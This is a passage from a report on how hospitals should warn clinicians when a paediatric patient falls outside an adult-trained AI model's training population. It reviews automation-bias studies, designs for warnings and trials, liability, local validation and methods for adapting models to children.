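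*Evidence-based usability design principles for medication alerting systems* recommends describing the problem in fewer than ten words and putting the background behind a link. "Heart size: adult limits, often wrong in young children" is nine words and covers the girl's case. If nobody had tested the program in children, an accurate eight-word warning would be "Patient is 4. Program not tested under 18." Both are more useful than "Use with caution", which would apply to any patient.

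### When the score is copied without the warning

The emergency doctor may type "AI: enlarged heart, 41%" into the girl's notes. A ward doctor who reads them the next morning will see the score but not the warning, and may assume that a colleague has judged the score reliable. The warning can also be lost when software copies the number into a discharge letter or feeds it into another risk score.

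Software can help keep the warning with the score by treating the two as one piece of text, so that a doctor who inserts the result gets "enlarged heart, 41% (patient aged 4; program not tested under 18)". A vendor can also print the warning on the result image so that it appears in screenshots. Neither method helps if the doctor retypes the number from memory. Withholding the score avoids the problem because the doctor has nothing to copy.

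### Who keeps the warning up to date?

The vendor knows which patients it tested the program on, but the hospital usually controls what appears in its health record. If the vendor later tests a new version on children aged three and over, it can change its own note in the same update, but a pop-up that the hospital built will still show "not tested under 18" until someone edits it.

Khan and Schnipper's interviews at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston suggest that adding the warning as an alert could take a while. A member of the information systems team said that changing an alert could take several months and that the team had fallen behind in reviewing alerts already in use. A clinical lead said that the person who requested an alert was usually absent when others designed it. Clinicians complained of false alarms, while the information systems team member considered an alert "really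 good" if staff accepted it even 20% of the time.

Building the warning is cheap by comparison. Khan and Schnipper cite a project in which 94 new drug alerts cost $252 to $518 each, plus 10–20% of that each year for maintenance. At those rates, warnings for ten models trained only on adults would cost at most about $5,200 to build and $1,000 a year to maintain, though population warnings may need more work than drug alerts.

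It would be sensible for the vendor to supply the age limits with each version of the model, and for the hospital to decide how to display them and name a clinician to review the warning after every update. The hospital could first run the warning silently, as a clinical lead at Brigham and Women's described doing for a few weeks to a month before switching an alert on. The department would then have its own count of daily warnings to replace the estimate of 484.

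## Do clinicians change their decisions when told of a model's limits?

Clinicians sometimes change their decisions when told of a model's limits, but nearly all the evidence comes from simulated cases. Some warnings have made people less likely to follow a model's mistakes, while others have had almost no effect. We know of no trial in real care that tested warnings that a patient falls outside a model's training population. The closest experiment recorded eight physicians' reactions to such a warning but did not measure whether it improved their decisions.

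### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that result. In a commission error, the clinician follows wrong advice, for example by ordering a heart scan for a healthy baby because a program flagged the heart. In an omission error, the clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt, for example by overlooking a lung nodule that the program did not mark.

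Wrong AI suggestions can greatly reduce even specialists' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's influence on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

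*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which wrong advice misled physicians whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human. A warning about the model may therefore not prevent all such errors.

Doctors also make the opposite error of ignoring good advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, gave 372 Danish primary care doctors written cases of possible urinary tract infection, followed by a test result. Some doctors read that the result came from an AI tool and others that it came from a urine dipstick, with the same stated accuracy. Doctors changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI result, and about a third of those who received it effectively ignored it. A warning that made such doctors more likely to ignore a model could do harm when the model was right.

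### Explanations did not rescue clinicians from a biased model

*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would spot a flawed model if they could see what its predictions were based on. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants each judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, deciding whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Clinicians chosen at random also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions.

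Some of the predictions came from deliberately biased models. One of these overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 and over, as Medical Xpress (2023) reports, so it failed in one age group much as an adult-trained model might fail in babies. Healthcare Dive gives the results as changes from the clinicians' accuracy without AI:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
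| Biased | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

The small improvement in the bottom row was not statistically significant. About two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that models could be biased in this way, which may be why the explanations did not alert them. The experiment did not test simply telling clinicians that the model overdiagnoses pneumonia in people over 80.

Later studies have also found little benefit from explanations. In one experiment cited in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced the prediction. The gain from adding this explanation was not statistically significant. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and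 colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different explanations. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not improve it compared with no explanation.

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care doctors photographs of skin conditions with a model's prediction, either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. Wrong predictions barely lowered the doctors' accuracy, but they had little accuracy to lose, since their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI.

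In a separate, easier task, 623 members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Wrong predictions lowered their accuracy more when a language model explained them (21.1 points) than when they were shown alone (14.6 points).

### The closest tests of a training-population warning

In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) tested a warning very similar to the one this report covers. Four radiologists and four other physicians looked for pneumonia on 26 chest X-rays using a mock AI system. Some of the X-rays looked like children's, and half of these came with a red box warning that the image was unlike the model's training data.

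Four of the eight physicians said the warning had led them to disregard the AI. All four non-radiologists wanted such warnings in future, but only one radiologist did. One physician found the warning useful because the model had evidently not been trained on many children. Another called it "more of a nuisance than anything", and a third had to reread it several times. A longer version of the warning included examples of typical training images, but nobody described them as useful.

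The experiment could not show whether the warning improved accuracy. Every physician saw the warning on the same X-rays, so any difference in accuracy could have come from the X-rays themselves. The split between the two groups is still informative because the physicians who wanted the warning relied more on the AI. An emergency doctor reading a child's X-ray at night is more like these physicians than like a radiologist.

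Radensky and colleagues then ran a larger test with 33 radiologists and a different warning, which marked predictions in which the model had very high or very low confidence. The warning did not significantly change the radiologists' accuracy. Each radiologist saw eight X-rays with such predictions, four of them marked with the warning. On average, they were already right about seven of the eight before they saw the AI's advice, so there was little room for improvement.

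A description of the training data can even increase trust in wrong advice. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to identify similar-looking animals and compare the sizes of crowds, with recommendations from real models. Some participants could choose to watch short videos about the model, including one on its training data, and others had to watch them. Those who watched the training-data video were more likely to follow wrong recommendations that looked normal. Some of them had chosen to watch it, so they may already have differed from the other participants. But requiring people to watch all the videos also raised agreement with the model, by 8 points in the crowd task and by a non-significant 3.7 points in the animal task.

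The videos described the models neutrally and did not warn of a mismatch. Participants may have taken the detail as a sign of quality. Clinicians could read a model card that lists 100,000 training patients and four famous hospitals the same way. We know of no experiment comparing clinicians' decisions with and without a model card or "nutrition label". ONC argued that clinicians hardly opened model cards, but that doesn't show whether reading one would change their decisions.

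### General warnings and ratings for each case

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested general warnings in three experiments. The participants were students and online volunteers, not clinicians. They imagined diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI advised them correctly on five types of sample and always wrongly on the sixth.

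| Experiment | Message before the task | Errors on the sixth type, with the AI's advice on screen |
|---|---|---|
| First, 175 people | "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% |
| | "80% of the recommendations made by the AI are correct" | 20% |
| | No figure | 29% |
| Second, 198 people | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | No warning | 30% |
| Third, 243 people | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% |
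| | No warning | 35% |
| | Warning, but no AI advice | 4% |

The second and third experiments used the same warning, which cut errors by more than 40% in one and made almost no difference in the other. In the first experiment, participants told that the AI had a 20% error rate did significantly better than those told nothing, but only in the second half of the assisted task. They did not do significantly better than those told that the AI was 80% correct, so the evidence for stating the error rate instead of the success rate is weak.

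None of the messages specified which samples the AI got wrong. The stated error rate of 20% was roughly right as an average, but the true rate was 0% for five sample types and 100% for the sixth. A patient-specific warning is meant to supply this missing information, so these experiments may understate what it could do.

A rating for each case has worked better, at least in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) asked 72 physicians trained in the use of AI to work through six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberately inserted, serious errors. Some physicians also saw a general statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a number and a coloured traffic light based on the average rating from three other language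 models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

Physicians received both parts together, so the trial cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also had an advantage over a warning based on the patient's age, which would be the same whether the recommendation was right or wrong. The traffic light was based on the recommendation, so it could turn red for a wrong one and green for a right one.

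Showing clinicians the model's confidence is riskier. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested this with 28 health professionals diagnosing breast cancer. High confidence scores led them to rely on the AI too much and made them less accurate. Low scores made them slower and less likely to agree with it. As described earlier, models trained on adults can be highly confident about healthy babies, so showing a confidence score could lead clinicians to trust the model when they most need to be cautious.

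### What clinicians say and what they decide

Several of these studies recorded both people's decisions and their feelings about the AI, and the feelings often did not match the decisions. The table also includes *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), in which 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians made decisions with and without a system that explained its predictions.

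| Study | Information given | Decisions | Stated trust or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making* | Predictions with interactive explanations | No significant gain in accuracy | Confidence rose |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | High confidence scores | Accuracy fell | Trust rose |
| Radensky and colleagues, 33 radiologists | Alerts for very high or low confidence | No significant change | No significant preference for the alerts |
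| Xu and colleagues, doctors | Explanations by a language model | No significant gain over a bare prediction | Confidence matched accuracy better |
| Vicente and Matute, third experiment | General warning | Almost no change while the AI was on | Trust of 6.2 out of 9, against 6.3 without the warning |

In the top two rows, a survey of the clinicians would have suggested that the added information had worked. Interviews have the same weakness. The physicians in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said they wanted error rates and worried about whether training data was representative. That is a good reason to offer the information, but it doesn't show that they would use it well. A hospital choosing between two warnings should compare the decisions clinicians make with each warning, not how much they like it.

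### What can a clinician do with "trained on adults only"?

The warning "Trained on adults only" gives a clinician a reason to be careful, but it doesn't include the direction or size of the model's error. Adult-trained programs miss many of children's lung nodules, so a doctor should distrust a scan reported as clear. They also tend to flag babies' hearts as enlarged, so a doctor should distrust that flag.

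A doctor who knows the false-alarm rate for the patient's age can better judge how much weight to give a flag. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 babies have an enlarged heart and a program finds 45 of them. If it also flags 6% of the healthy babies, or 57, then 45 of its 102 flags are right (44%). If it flags half of the healthy babies, as the Cincinnati team's models did at worst in the first year of life, it raises 475 false alarms and only 9% of its flags are right. A doctor who knew this would give a flag very little weight, since it raises the chance of an enlarged heart only from 5% to 9%.

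To interpret a negative result, the doctor also needs to know the program's sensitivity. In this example, the second program left 480 babies unflagged, and only 5 of them, about 1%, have an enlarged heart. The program would still be useful for ruling the condition out, but a doctor who read "trained on adults only" and ignored all its results would lose that benefit.

Many doctors will not do this arithmetic correctly. In the Danish experiment, the dipstick and the AI both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%. For a patient with a 50% chance of infection, a positive result raises the chance to 67% and a negative one lowers it to 25%, so the negative result is more informative. Doctors allowed for this when they used the dipstick, but they treated the AI's two results as equally informative and prescribed more antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.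 Suresh and colleagues also found that people who watched a video about a model's accuracy trusted it no more when the stated figure was 93% than when it was 72%.

A better warning would therefore do the calculation for the doctor: "In babies this age, about 9 in 100 of these flags are right." The figure depends on how common the condition is locally, so the hospital would have to supply or check it. If nobody has measured the error rate, a message can still indicate which way the model is likely to err, for example "uses adult limits for heart size". No study described here compared any of these messages with "trained on adults only".

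### When no warning appears

Clinicians who are used to seeing warnings may assume that the model is safe for a patient when no warning appears. This false reassurance could make a partial warning system worse than none for the patients it fails to identify.

The FDA labels counted by Zapotoczny and colleagues show how often this could happen. Suppose a hospital used all 946 devices whose labels they sorted by age, and its software warned clinicians treating a child whenever a device was labeled "adults only". It would warn about 237 devices and give no warning for the other 709. Only 42 of those 709 (6%) have labels that give specific ages for children. Most of the rest have labels that don't mention age.

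There is only indirect evidence that clinicians would misinterpret the absence of a warning. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, researchers ran experiments with physicians without telling them whether the AI had been validated. The researchers thought it reasonable to assume that the physicians believed it was validated and error-free, but did not ask them. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage Program*, a doctor said that a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity gave her "mental reassurance" when it reported an X-ray as normal. If the briefing described tests on adults, that reassurance would be misplaced for a child.

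Warnings may also raise trust in the whole system. One physician in the Radensky study said that an alert about a strange explanation from the model had increased their confidence in the AI, because the system had detected its own problem. This added confidence is reasonable if the system detects most problems, but not if it has information on age limits for only a quarter of its models.

Software could reduce the risk by always displaying "tested at this age", "not tested at this age" or "tested ages unknown". But "tested ages unknown" would appear on most results at first, and staff might soon stop noticing it. A hospital could limit this by asking vendors for the missing ages before turning the display on.

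### The trial that is missing

A trial in real care could take place in emergency departments that already show doctors the results of an adult-trained chest X-ray program for children. It would compare three groups:

- Doctors in the first see the result with no message, as now.
- Doctors in the second also see "trained on adults only".
- Doctors in the third see how often such a result is right at the child's age.

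The researchers should randomly assign doctors rather than patients, because a doctor who learned from a message about one child that the program overestimates heart size would remember it for the next child, whichever group that child was in. Doctors in the same department would still talk to one another, which would make the messages look less effective than they are. Assigning whole departments would avoid this, but the study would need many more departments.

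The main outcome should be how often doctors act on a wrong result. A panel of paediatric radiologists, unaware of which message the doctor saw, would decide which results were wrong. The researchers should also count how often doctors reject a correct result, because a message that made doctors ignore the program altogether would also stop them acting on its wrong results. Override rates would not adequately replace these measures, since a doctor may close a warning and still heed it.

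The size of the trial depends on how much difference a message makes. If doctors follow a share p₁ of wrong results without a message and p₂ with one, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

wrong results needed per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 30% to 20%, this gives 290 X-rays in each group that the program gets wrong. Decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar, which might raise the number to about 420. If the program is wrong about one child in eight, as in the 2022 Korean study, each group needs about 3,400 X-rays in total, and the whole trial needs about 10,000. The emergency department imagined earlier produces four such X-rays a day, so seven departments of that size would need about a year.

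A year would also be long enough to see whether doctors stop noticing the messages. To test for false reassurance, the researchers could follow the same doctors' decisions about adults, for whom the program would show no warning. If doctors in the second and third groups followed more of the program's wrong results in adults than doctors in the first group did, the warnings for children would be making care worse for adults.

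A simulated version could come first and would cost far less. Jabbour and colleagues completed their survey of 457 clinicians in about ten months, and a similar survey could use stored X-rays of children whose diagnoses are known. Researchers could test several wordings and drop those that clinicians misunderstand before any message reaches a real patient's record.

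## What should happen after a warning?

After a warning, a hospital can let clinicians use the model's output with caution, block the output, or have the model adapted to the new group. Blocking is the safer default for babies and for any output that no clinician checks. Cautious use is easier to justify in older children, once someone has measured how well the model works for them. Adaptation can recover much of the lost accuracy, but most hospitals can't do it alone, and an adapted model needs testing like any other.

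### Off-label use in children

Doctors who treat children routinely use drugs and devices off-label, because most of these products are not specifically authorised by the FDA for children. Baylor College of Medicine's *Beyond the label* (2026) describes AI devices as the newest and fastest-growing part of this problem.

The main argument for treating AI the same way is that children would otherwise have very few AI tools. Only 18 of 723 authorised radiology AI devices had labels specifically for children, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout*. The Korean researchers who tested the Lunit program also argue that chest X-rays matter even more in children than in adults, because doctors cannot freely use advanced imaging on children (quoted in Health Imaging's *AI software approved for use on adult chest X-rays shows promise*). Off-label AI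 also has one advantage over an off-label drug, which is that a radiologist can compare the program's output with the X-ray before acting on it, whereas a drug's effects appear only after the child has taken it.

Medical AI programs differ from drugs in other ways. A doctor who prescribes a drug off-label decides for one child and can adjust the dose to the child's weight. A hospital that switches on a program designed for adults may run it on every child who arrives without anyone deciding to, and doctors have no similar way to adjust its score. A drug also stays the same for years, while a developer may retrain a program several times, so experience with one version may not apply to the next.

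Off-label practice is therefore a reasonable precedent when a clinician chooses to use a program for a particular child and can check the result, but a poor one for running the program automatically on all children.

### Caution or a block?

| Response | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use with caution | The child keeps the benefit of correct results | Clinicians follow errors that nobody has measured |
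| Block | Nobody acts on a wrong result | The child loses correct results too, perhaps with no alternative |
| Adapt | The model may become accurate enough for normal use | Adaptation can fail, or make the model worse for other patients |

The choice between cautioning clinicians and blocking the model depends largely on whether someone would notice a mistake. In *From Adult Renal Masses to Pediatric Wilms Tumors*, de Boer, Buser and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline kidney tumours on adults' MRI scans and tested it on 45 children with Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer. Its median Dice score was 0.85, against 0.90 for a model trained on children. But it scored zero in five of the children, including three, all under 10 months old, for whom it outlined nothing.

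A radiologist would notice a missing outline at once and draw one by hand, so cautious use of this model might do little harm. A missed lung nodule is harder to notice, because the output looks the same as for a healthy child.

Blocking a program takes away the most help in a hospital with no radiologist on duty at night. But staff there are also the least likely to catch a wrong result, so a staff shortage alone is not a good reason to allow an untested program.

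Hospitals can often avoid the dilemma by blocking only the least reliable results. The Lunit program's errors were concentrated in children aged two and under and in its judgements of heart size. If the software allows it, a hospital could hide all the program's results for children aged two and under, and only the heart size result for older children.

### Who is responsible?

A review described by AuntMinnieEurope recommends that radiologists remain responsible for checking AI output for children, and that hospitals avoid issuing reports without a radiologist until the evidence is stronger. This professional advice is not legally binding, and there seems to be no settled law on who is liable when a model harms a patient outside its stated population.

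Under general negligence principles, a US court usually asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful doctor would have. A doctor who dismissed a warning about a child's age, then followed the result of a model trained on adults without checking it, would find that hard to defend. The hospital's software would probably have a record of the warning.

Even after a warning, it isn't fair to leave everything to the doctor. The developer knows which patients it tested, and the hospital decides whether to run the program on children. A hospital that switches it on for everyone and adds "use with caution" passes the risk to a doctor who has no figures to judge it by. It would be more reasonable to hold the developer responsible for stating which patients it tested, the hospital for allowing use on other patients, and the doctor for the decision about the individual child.

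Adapting a model can shift responsibility for it. Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, although these rules do not yet apply to medical devices. Once they do, a hospital that retrains a commercial model on children's data could have to meet obligations meant for a manufacturer.

### Testing the model on local children

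In 2023 a working group of the American College of Radiology recommended testing adult algorithms on groups of children before using them in children, as Imaging Technology News (2023) reported. A hospital could do this in six steps:

1. A committee decides what the model must achieve in each age band before anyone sees the results. It might require a sensitivity of at least 80% and set a limit on false alarms.
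2. Staff collect past scans or records of children and establish the correct diagnoses. Clinicians who have not seen the model's output settle the unclear cases.
3. Technicians run the model on these patients, using the same version and cut-off that the hospital plans to use in care.
4. Analysts calculate sensitivity, specificity and the share of correct flags for each age band. They do the same for adults at the hospital. If the model also falls short in adults, the hospital's equipment or records may be part of the cause.
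5. The hospital runs the model silently on current patients. This shows whether the data arrives in time and whether the score appears before the doctor has already made the diagnosis.
6. The committee decides for each age band whether to show the result, show it with a warning or block it. Staff repeat the test after each update.

*AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety* recommends that each hospital have a committee of clinicians and managers set its own standards for acceptable accuracy. A standard for false alarms has to account for the staff available. Children's Hospital Association's *Can AI Predict Sepsis in Children?* (2026) describes models with an AUROC above 92%. When set to miss few cases, they triggered 45 to 68 evaluations for each child they found who would develop sepsis. A department with 17 such children a year would need roughly 770 to 1,160 evaluations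 to find them all, or two to three a day.

### A children's model can fall short too

Local testing matters even when the developer built the model for children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* examined such a model in two emergency departments of a large children's health system. When the researchers accounted for the cut-off the hospitals used and the timing of each alert, the model predicted sepsis less well than the vendor had reported. They point to differences in workflow, record-keeping and patients to explain the gap. An age mismatch is an unlikely cause.

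The model may still have been worth using. After its introduction, the average time to a first antibiotic fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a change of borderline statistical significance. Hospitals should therefore judge a model by their own standard for useful performance, and not reject it merely because it falls short of the vendor's figures.

In *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, Marcinkevičs, Sokol and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop between two German hospitals. They trained models on 430 children with suspected appendicitis in Regensburg and tested them on 301 in Düsseldorf. The best diagnostic model's AUROC fell from 96% to 85%. The Düsseldorf children were slightly younger, but practice also differed. Staff recorded seeing the appendix on ultrasound in 65% of the children in Regensburg and 24% in Düsseldorf.

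Retraining with 80% of the Düsseldorf patients added raised the AUROC only to 87%. About 60 children were left for the test, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

### Why a few sick children are not enough

Suppose a general hospital sees 5,000 children a year in its emergency department. If 0.34% have sepsis, as in the later period of the two-department study, the hospital has 17 cases. Suppose the model finds 14 of them, a sensitivity of 82%. A standard formula for the 95% confidence interval is

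[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is the measured sensitivity, n is the number of sick children and z is 1.96.

| Group tested | Children with sepsis | Found by the model | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babies under one, one year | 5 | 4 | 80% | 38–96% |
| All children, one year | 17 | 14 | 82% | 59–94% |
| All children, eight years | 136 | 112 | 82% | 75–88% |

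After a year, the hospital can't tell whether the model finds three-fifths of the children with sepsis or nearly all of them. The result is almost uninformative for babies. Even if the model found all 17 cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 82%.

The 4,983 children without sepsis make specificity much easier to measure. If specificity is 95%, the interval runs only from about 94% to 96%. A hospital can therefore learn quickly whether a model raises too many false alarms, but may need years to learn how many sick children it misses.

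Real studies have the same difficulty. *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model* (Guo, Fries and colleagues, 2024) used records from a children's hospital in Toronto. Only 92 of 37,960 inpatients had the low blood sodium that one of the study's models was meant to predict. That model's AUROC was 78%, with an interval from 58% to 96%, so its performance could have been anywhere from little better than guessing to close to perfect.

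Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling results. Ten hospitals of this size would together have about 170 cases of sepsis a year. Each should still run its own silent test, because the model could do well on average and still fail badly at one of them.

### Adapting a model without children's diagnoses

The easiest way to adapt a model is to change its cut-off. The Lunit program ranked children's X-rays well, but with the adult cut-off it missed half of the collapsed lungs in the youngest children. A lower cut-off would catch more of them but also cause more false alarms. Changing the cut-off would not help a model that ranks children's X-rays badly.

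Developers can also use children's scans without diagnosis labels. *TUNA-Net* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) used 11,652 labelled adult X-rays and 5,232 children's X-rays with the labels removed. The researchers trained networks to redraw the adult X-rays to look like children's, and used classifiers to keep signs of pneumonia from appearing or disappearing. They trained the final model on the redrawn images and the adults' diagnoses, then tested it on 624 other children's X-rays.

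| Method | AUROC for pneumonia in children |
|---|---|
| Adult model, unchanged | 89.3% |
| Redrawing with no safeguard for the diagnosis | 80.4% |
| TUNA-Net | 96.3% |
| Model trained on children's labelled X-rays | 98.1% |

TUNA-Net closed about four-fifths of the gap between the adult model and the model trained on children. Redrawing without the safeguard did more harm than good, because it added signs of pneumonia to some images of healthy lungs and removed them from some images of diseased ones.

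This gain probably overstates what most hospitals could expect, because the children's X-rays came from the Guangzhou collection. Healthy and diseased lungs were easier to tell apart there than in the four other collections examined in *Characterizing Datasets to Anticipate Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Performance for Radiographic Pneumonia Detection* (Hossain, Hasan and colleagues, 2026). Hossain and colleagues also tested a simpler method that trains a model to ignore features revealing which collection an image came from. Across 20 pairings of collections, it raised the average AUROC from 83% to 87%.

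The hardest test was on children aged 3 to 35 months in rural Bangladesh, where the average was 76% even after adaptation. These figures are also optimistic, because the researchers reported the best result each model reached on the test images during training. A hospital without diagnoses for its own images could not have known which version of the model was best.

Another method needs no children's scans. In *PSAT*, Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025) shrank adult CT scans more than usual during training to imitate smaller bodies. The Dice score for children's bladders rose from 0.66 to 0.80 on a public collection and from 0.66 to 0.84 at a separate hospital.

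Retraining more of a model on adults is less dependable. When Inácio and colleagues did this, the AUROC in children rose for five of the eight models but fell from 79% to 77% for MedCLIP, one of the best.

### Adding children to the training data

Training on a fairly small number of labelled scans from children can greatly improve a model's performance on them. *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma* describes a model trained on CT scans from 56 children to outline a childhood liver cancer. Its Dice score was 0.86, compared with 0.55 for an adult-trained model. The benefit may be greatest in the youngest children. In a study of lung outlining covered by Laborie and colleagues, training only on children's data raised the score in the youngest age group to 0.93, from 0.64–0.88 with adult data, but gave no advantage in the two older groups.

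Further training can also adapt models that use health records. Guo's team took a model trained on 2.57 million patients at Stanford and continued its training on the Toronto hospital's own records. On average, it then needed 128 labelled examples per task to match a conventional model trained on all the hospital's labelled examples. A second model came from a Boston hospital where the median inpatient age was 56. The same further training raised its AUROC for predicting children's deaths in hospital from 89% to 95%.

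*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in acute respiratory distress syndrome management* cites a similar result from intensive care. A model trained on adults and then adjusted for children had an average AUROC of 90%, compared with 87% for a simple regression trained on children. The two methods differ too much for this result to show that starting with adults is better.

Retraining a model on a very small sample can make it less accurate. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) reports that retraining a model on two images to adapt it to a new handheld ultrasound probe raised its average error from 9.5 to 11.8 mm. None of the larger training sets tested significantly improved on the original model. The study changed the device rather than the patients' age, but a hospital that retrains a model on a handful of children's scans faces the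 same risk.

Retraining a model only on children can also make it less accurate on adults. Kirscher's team measured this with CT scans. The table shows Dice scores for the prostate, which is tiny in young boys.

| Training patients | Adults | Children, public collection | Children, separate hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults only | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Adults and children together | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
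| Children only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

When the researchers retrained the adult model only on children's data, its score for adults' prostates fell to zero. Keeping adults in the retraining data prevented this. A general hospital should therefore prefer mixed training, or keep separate models and choose between them by the patient's date of birth.

Mixed training also worked on health records from Duke University's hospitals, where children accounted for only 6% of 42,209 planned operations. Models built from many decision trees predicted children's admission to intensive care about as well after training on all patients as after training on children alone. A simpler regression model did worse with mixed data because it gave each risk factor the same weight at every age. Letting the weights vary with age narrowed the gap.

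### What the radiology societies recommend

*AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by paediatric imaging societies published in February 2026, proposes safety ratings for AI tools used on children, modelled partly on film and video game age ratings. It also recommends that vendors provide results by age group and that tools go through periodic licence renewals.

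The societies want paediatric radiologists to help choose and introduce AI tools in hospitals, and they want people to review the results. They recommend sorting uses into high, medium and low risk. They consider AI not ready for investigations of suspected child abuse, where a wrong result could have grave consequences for a family.

The societies consider paediatric radiologists especially important in understaffed centres and hospitals that treat both adults and children, but these places often have none. A smaller hospital could ask a regional children's hospital to review its plans and share test results by age band. It could also join a pooled study, since it will rarely have enough sick children to measure sensitivity itself.

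Until it has such results, the hospital could block adult-only models for children under two and block any output that its staff cannot check. For older children, it could allow a model to give a second opinion after a doctor has read the scan. If a child's scan is urgent and no specialist is available, sending it to a remote paediatric radiologist is safer than relying on an untested model.

### Reporting errors to the developer

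Developers can't correct the errors a model makes on children unless someone reports them. US hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused, but they don't have to report a false alarm that a radiologist corrects in seconds. The joint statement recommends that hospitals record adverse events in their incident systems and give developers regular feedback. It also recommends registries such as the American College of Radiology's Assess-AI, which collects data on how algorithms perform in practice and could track results by age.

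A useful report would give:

- the model's version and cut-off
- the child's age, in months for the youngest
- the model's result and the correct diagnosis
- whether a warning appeared, and what the clinician did

The warning itself could include a button that fills in everything except the diagnosis and the clinician's response.

Developers also need to know how many children the model analysed. Ten false alarms among 50 babies is an error rate of 20%, while ten among 5,000 is 0.2%. Staff need to look for missed disease separately, because clinicians notice a wrong flag more easily than a missing one. Each month, they could list the children with a final diagnosis such as pneumonia and check what the model had reported for each.

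With enough reports, a developer could narrow the stated age range, change the cut-off for one age band or retrain the model. If it retrains the model, it should leave some of the reported children out of the training data and test the new version on their scans.
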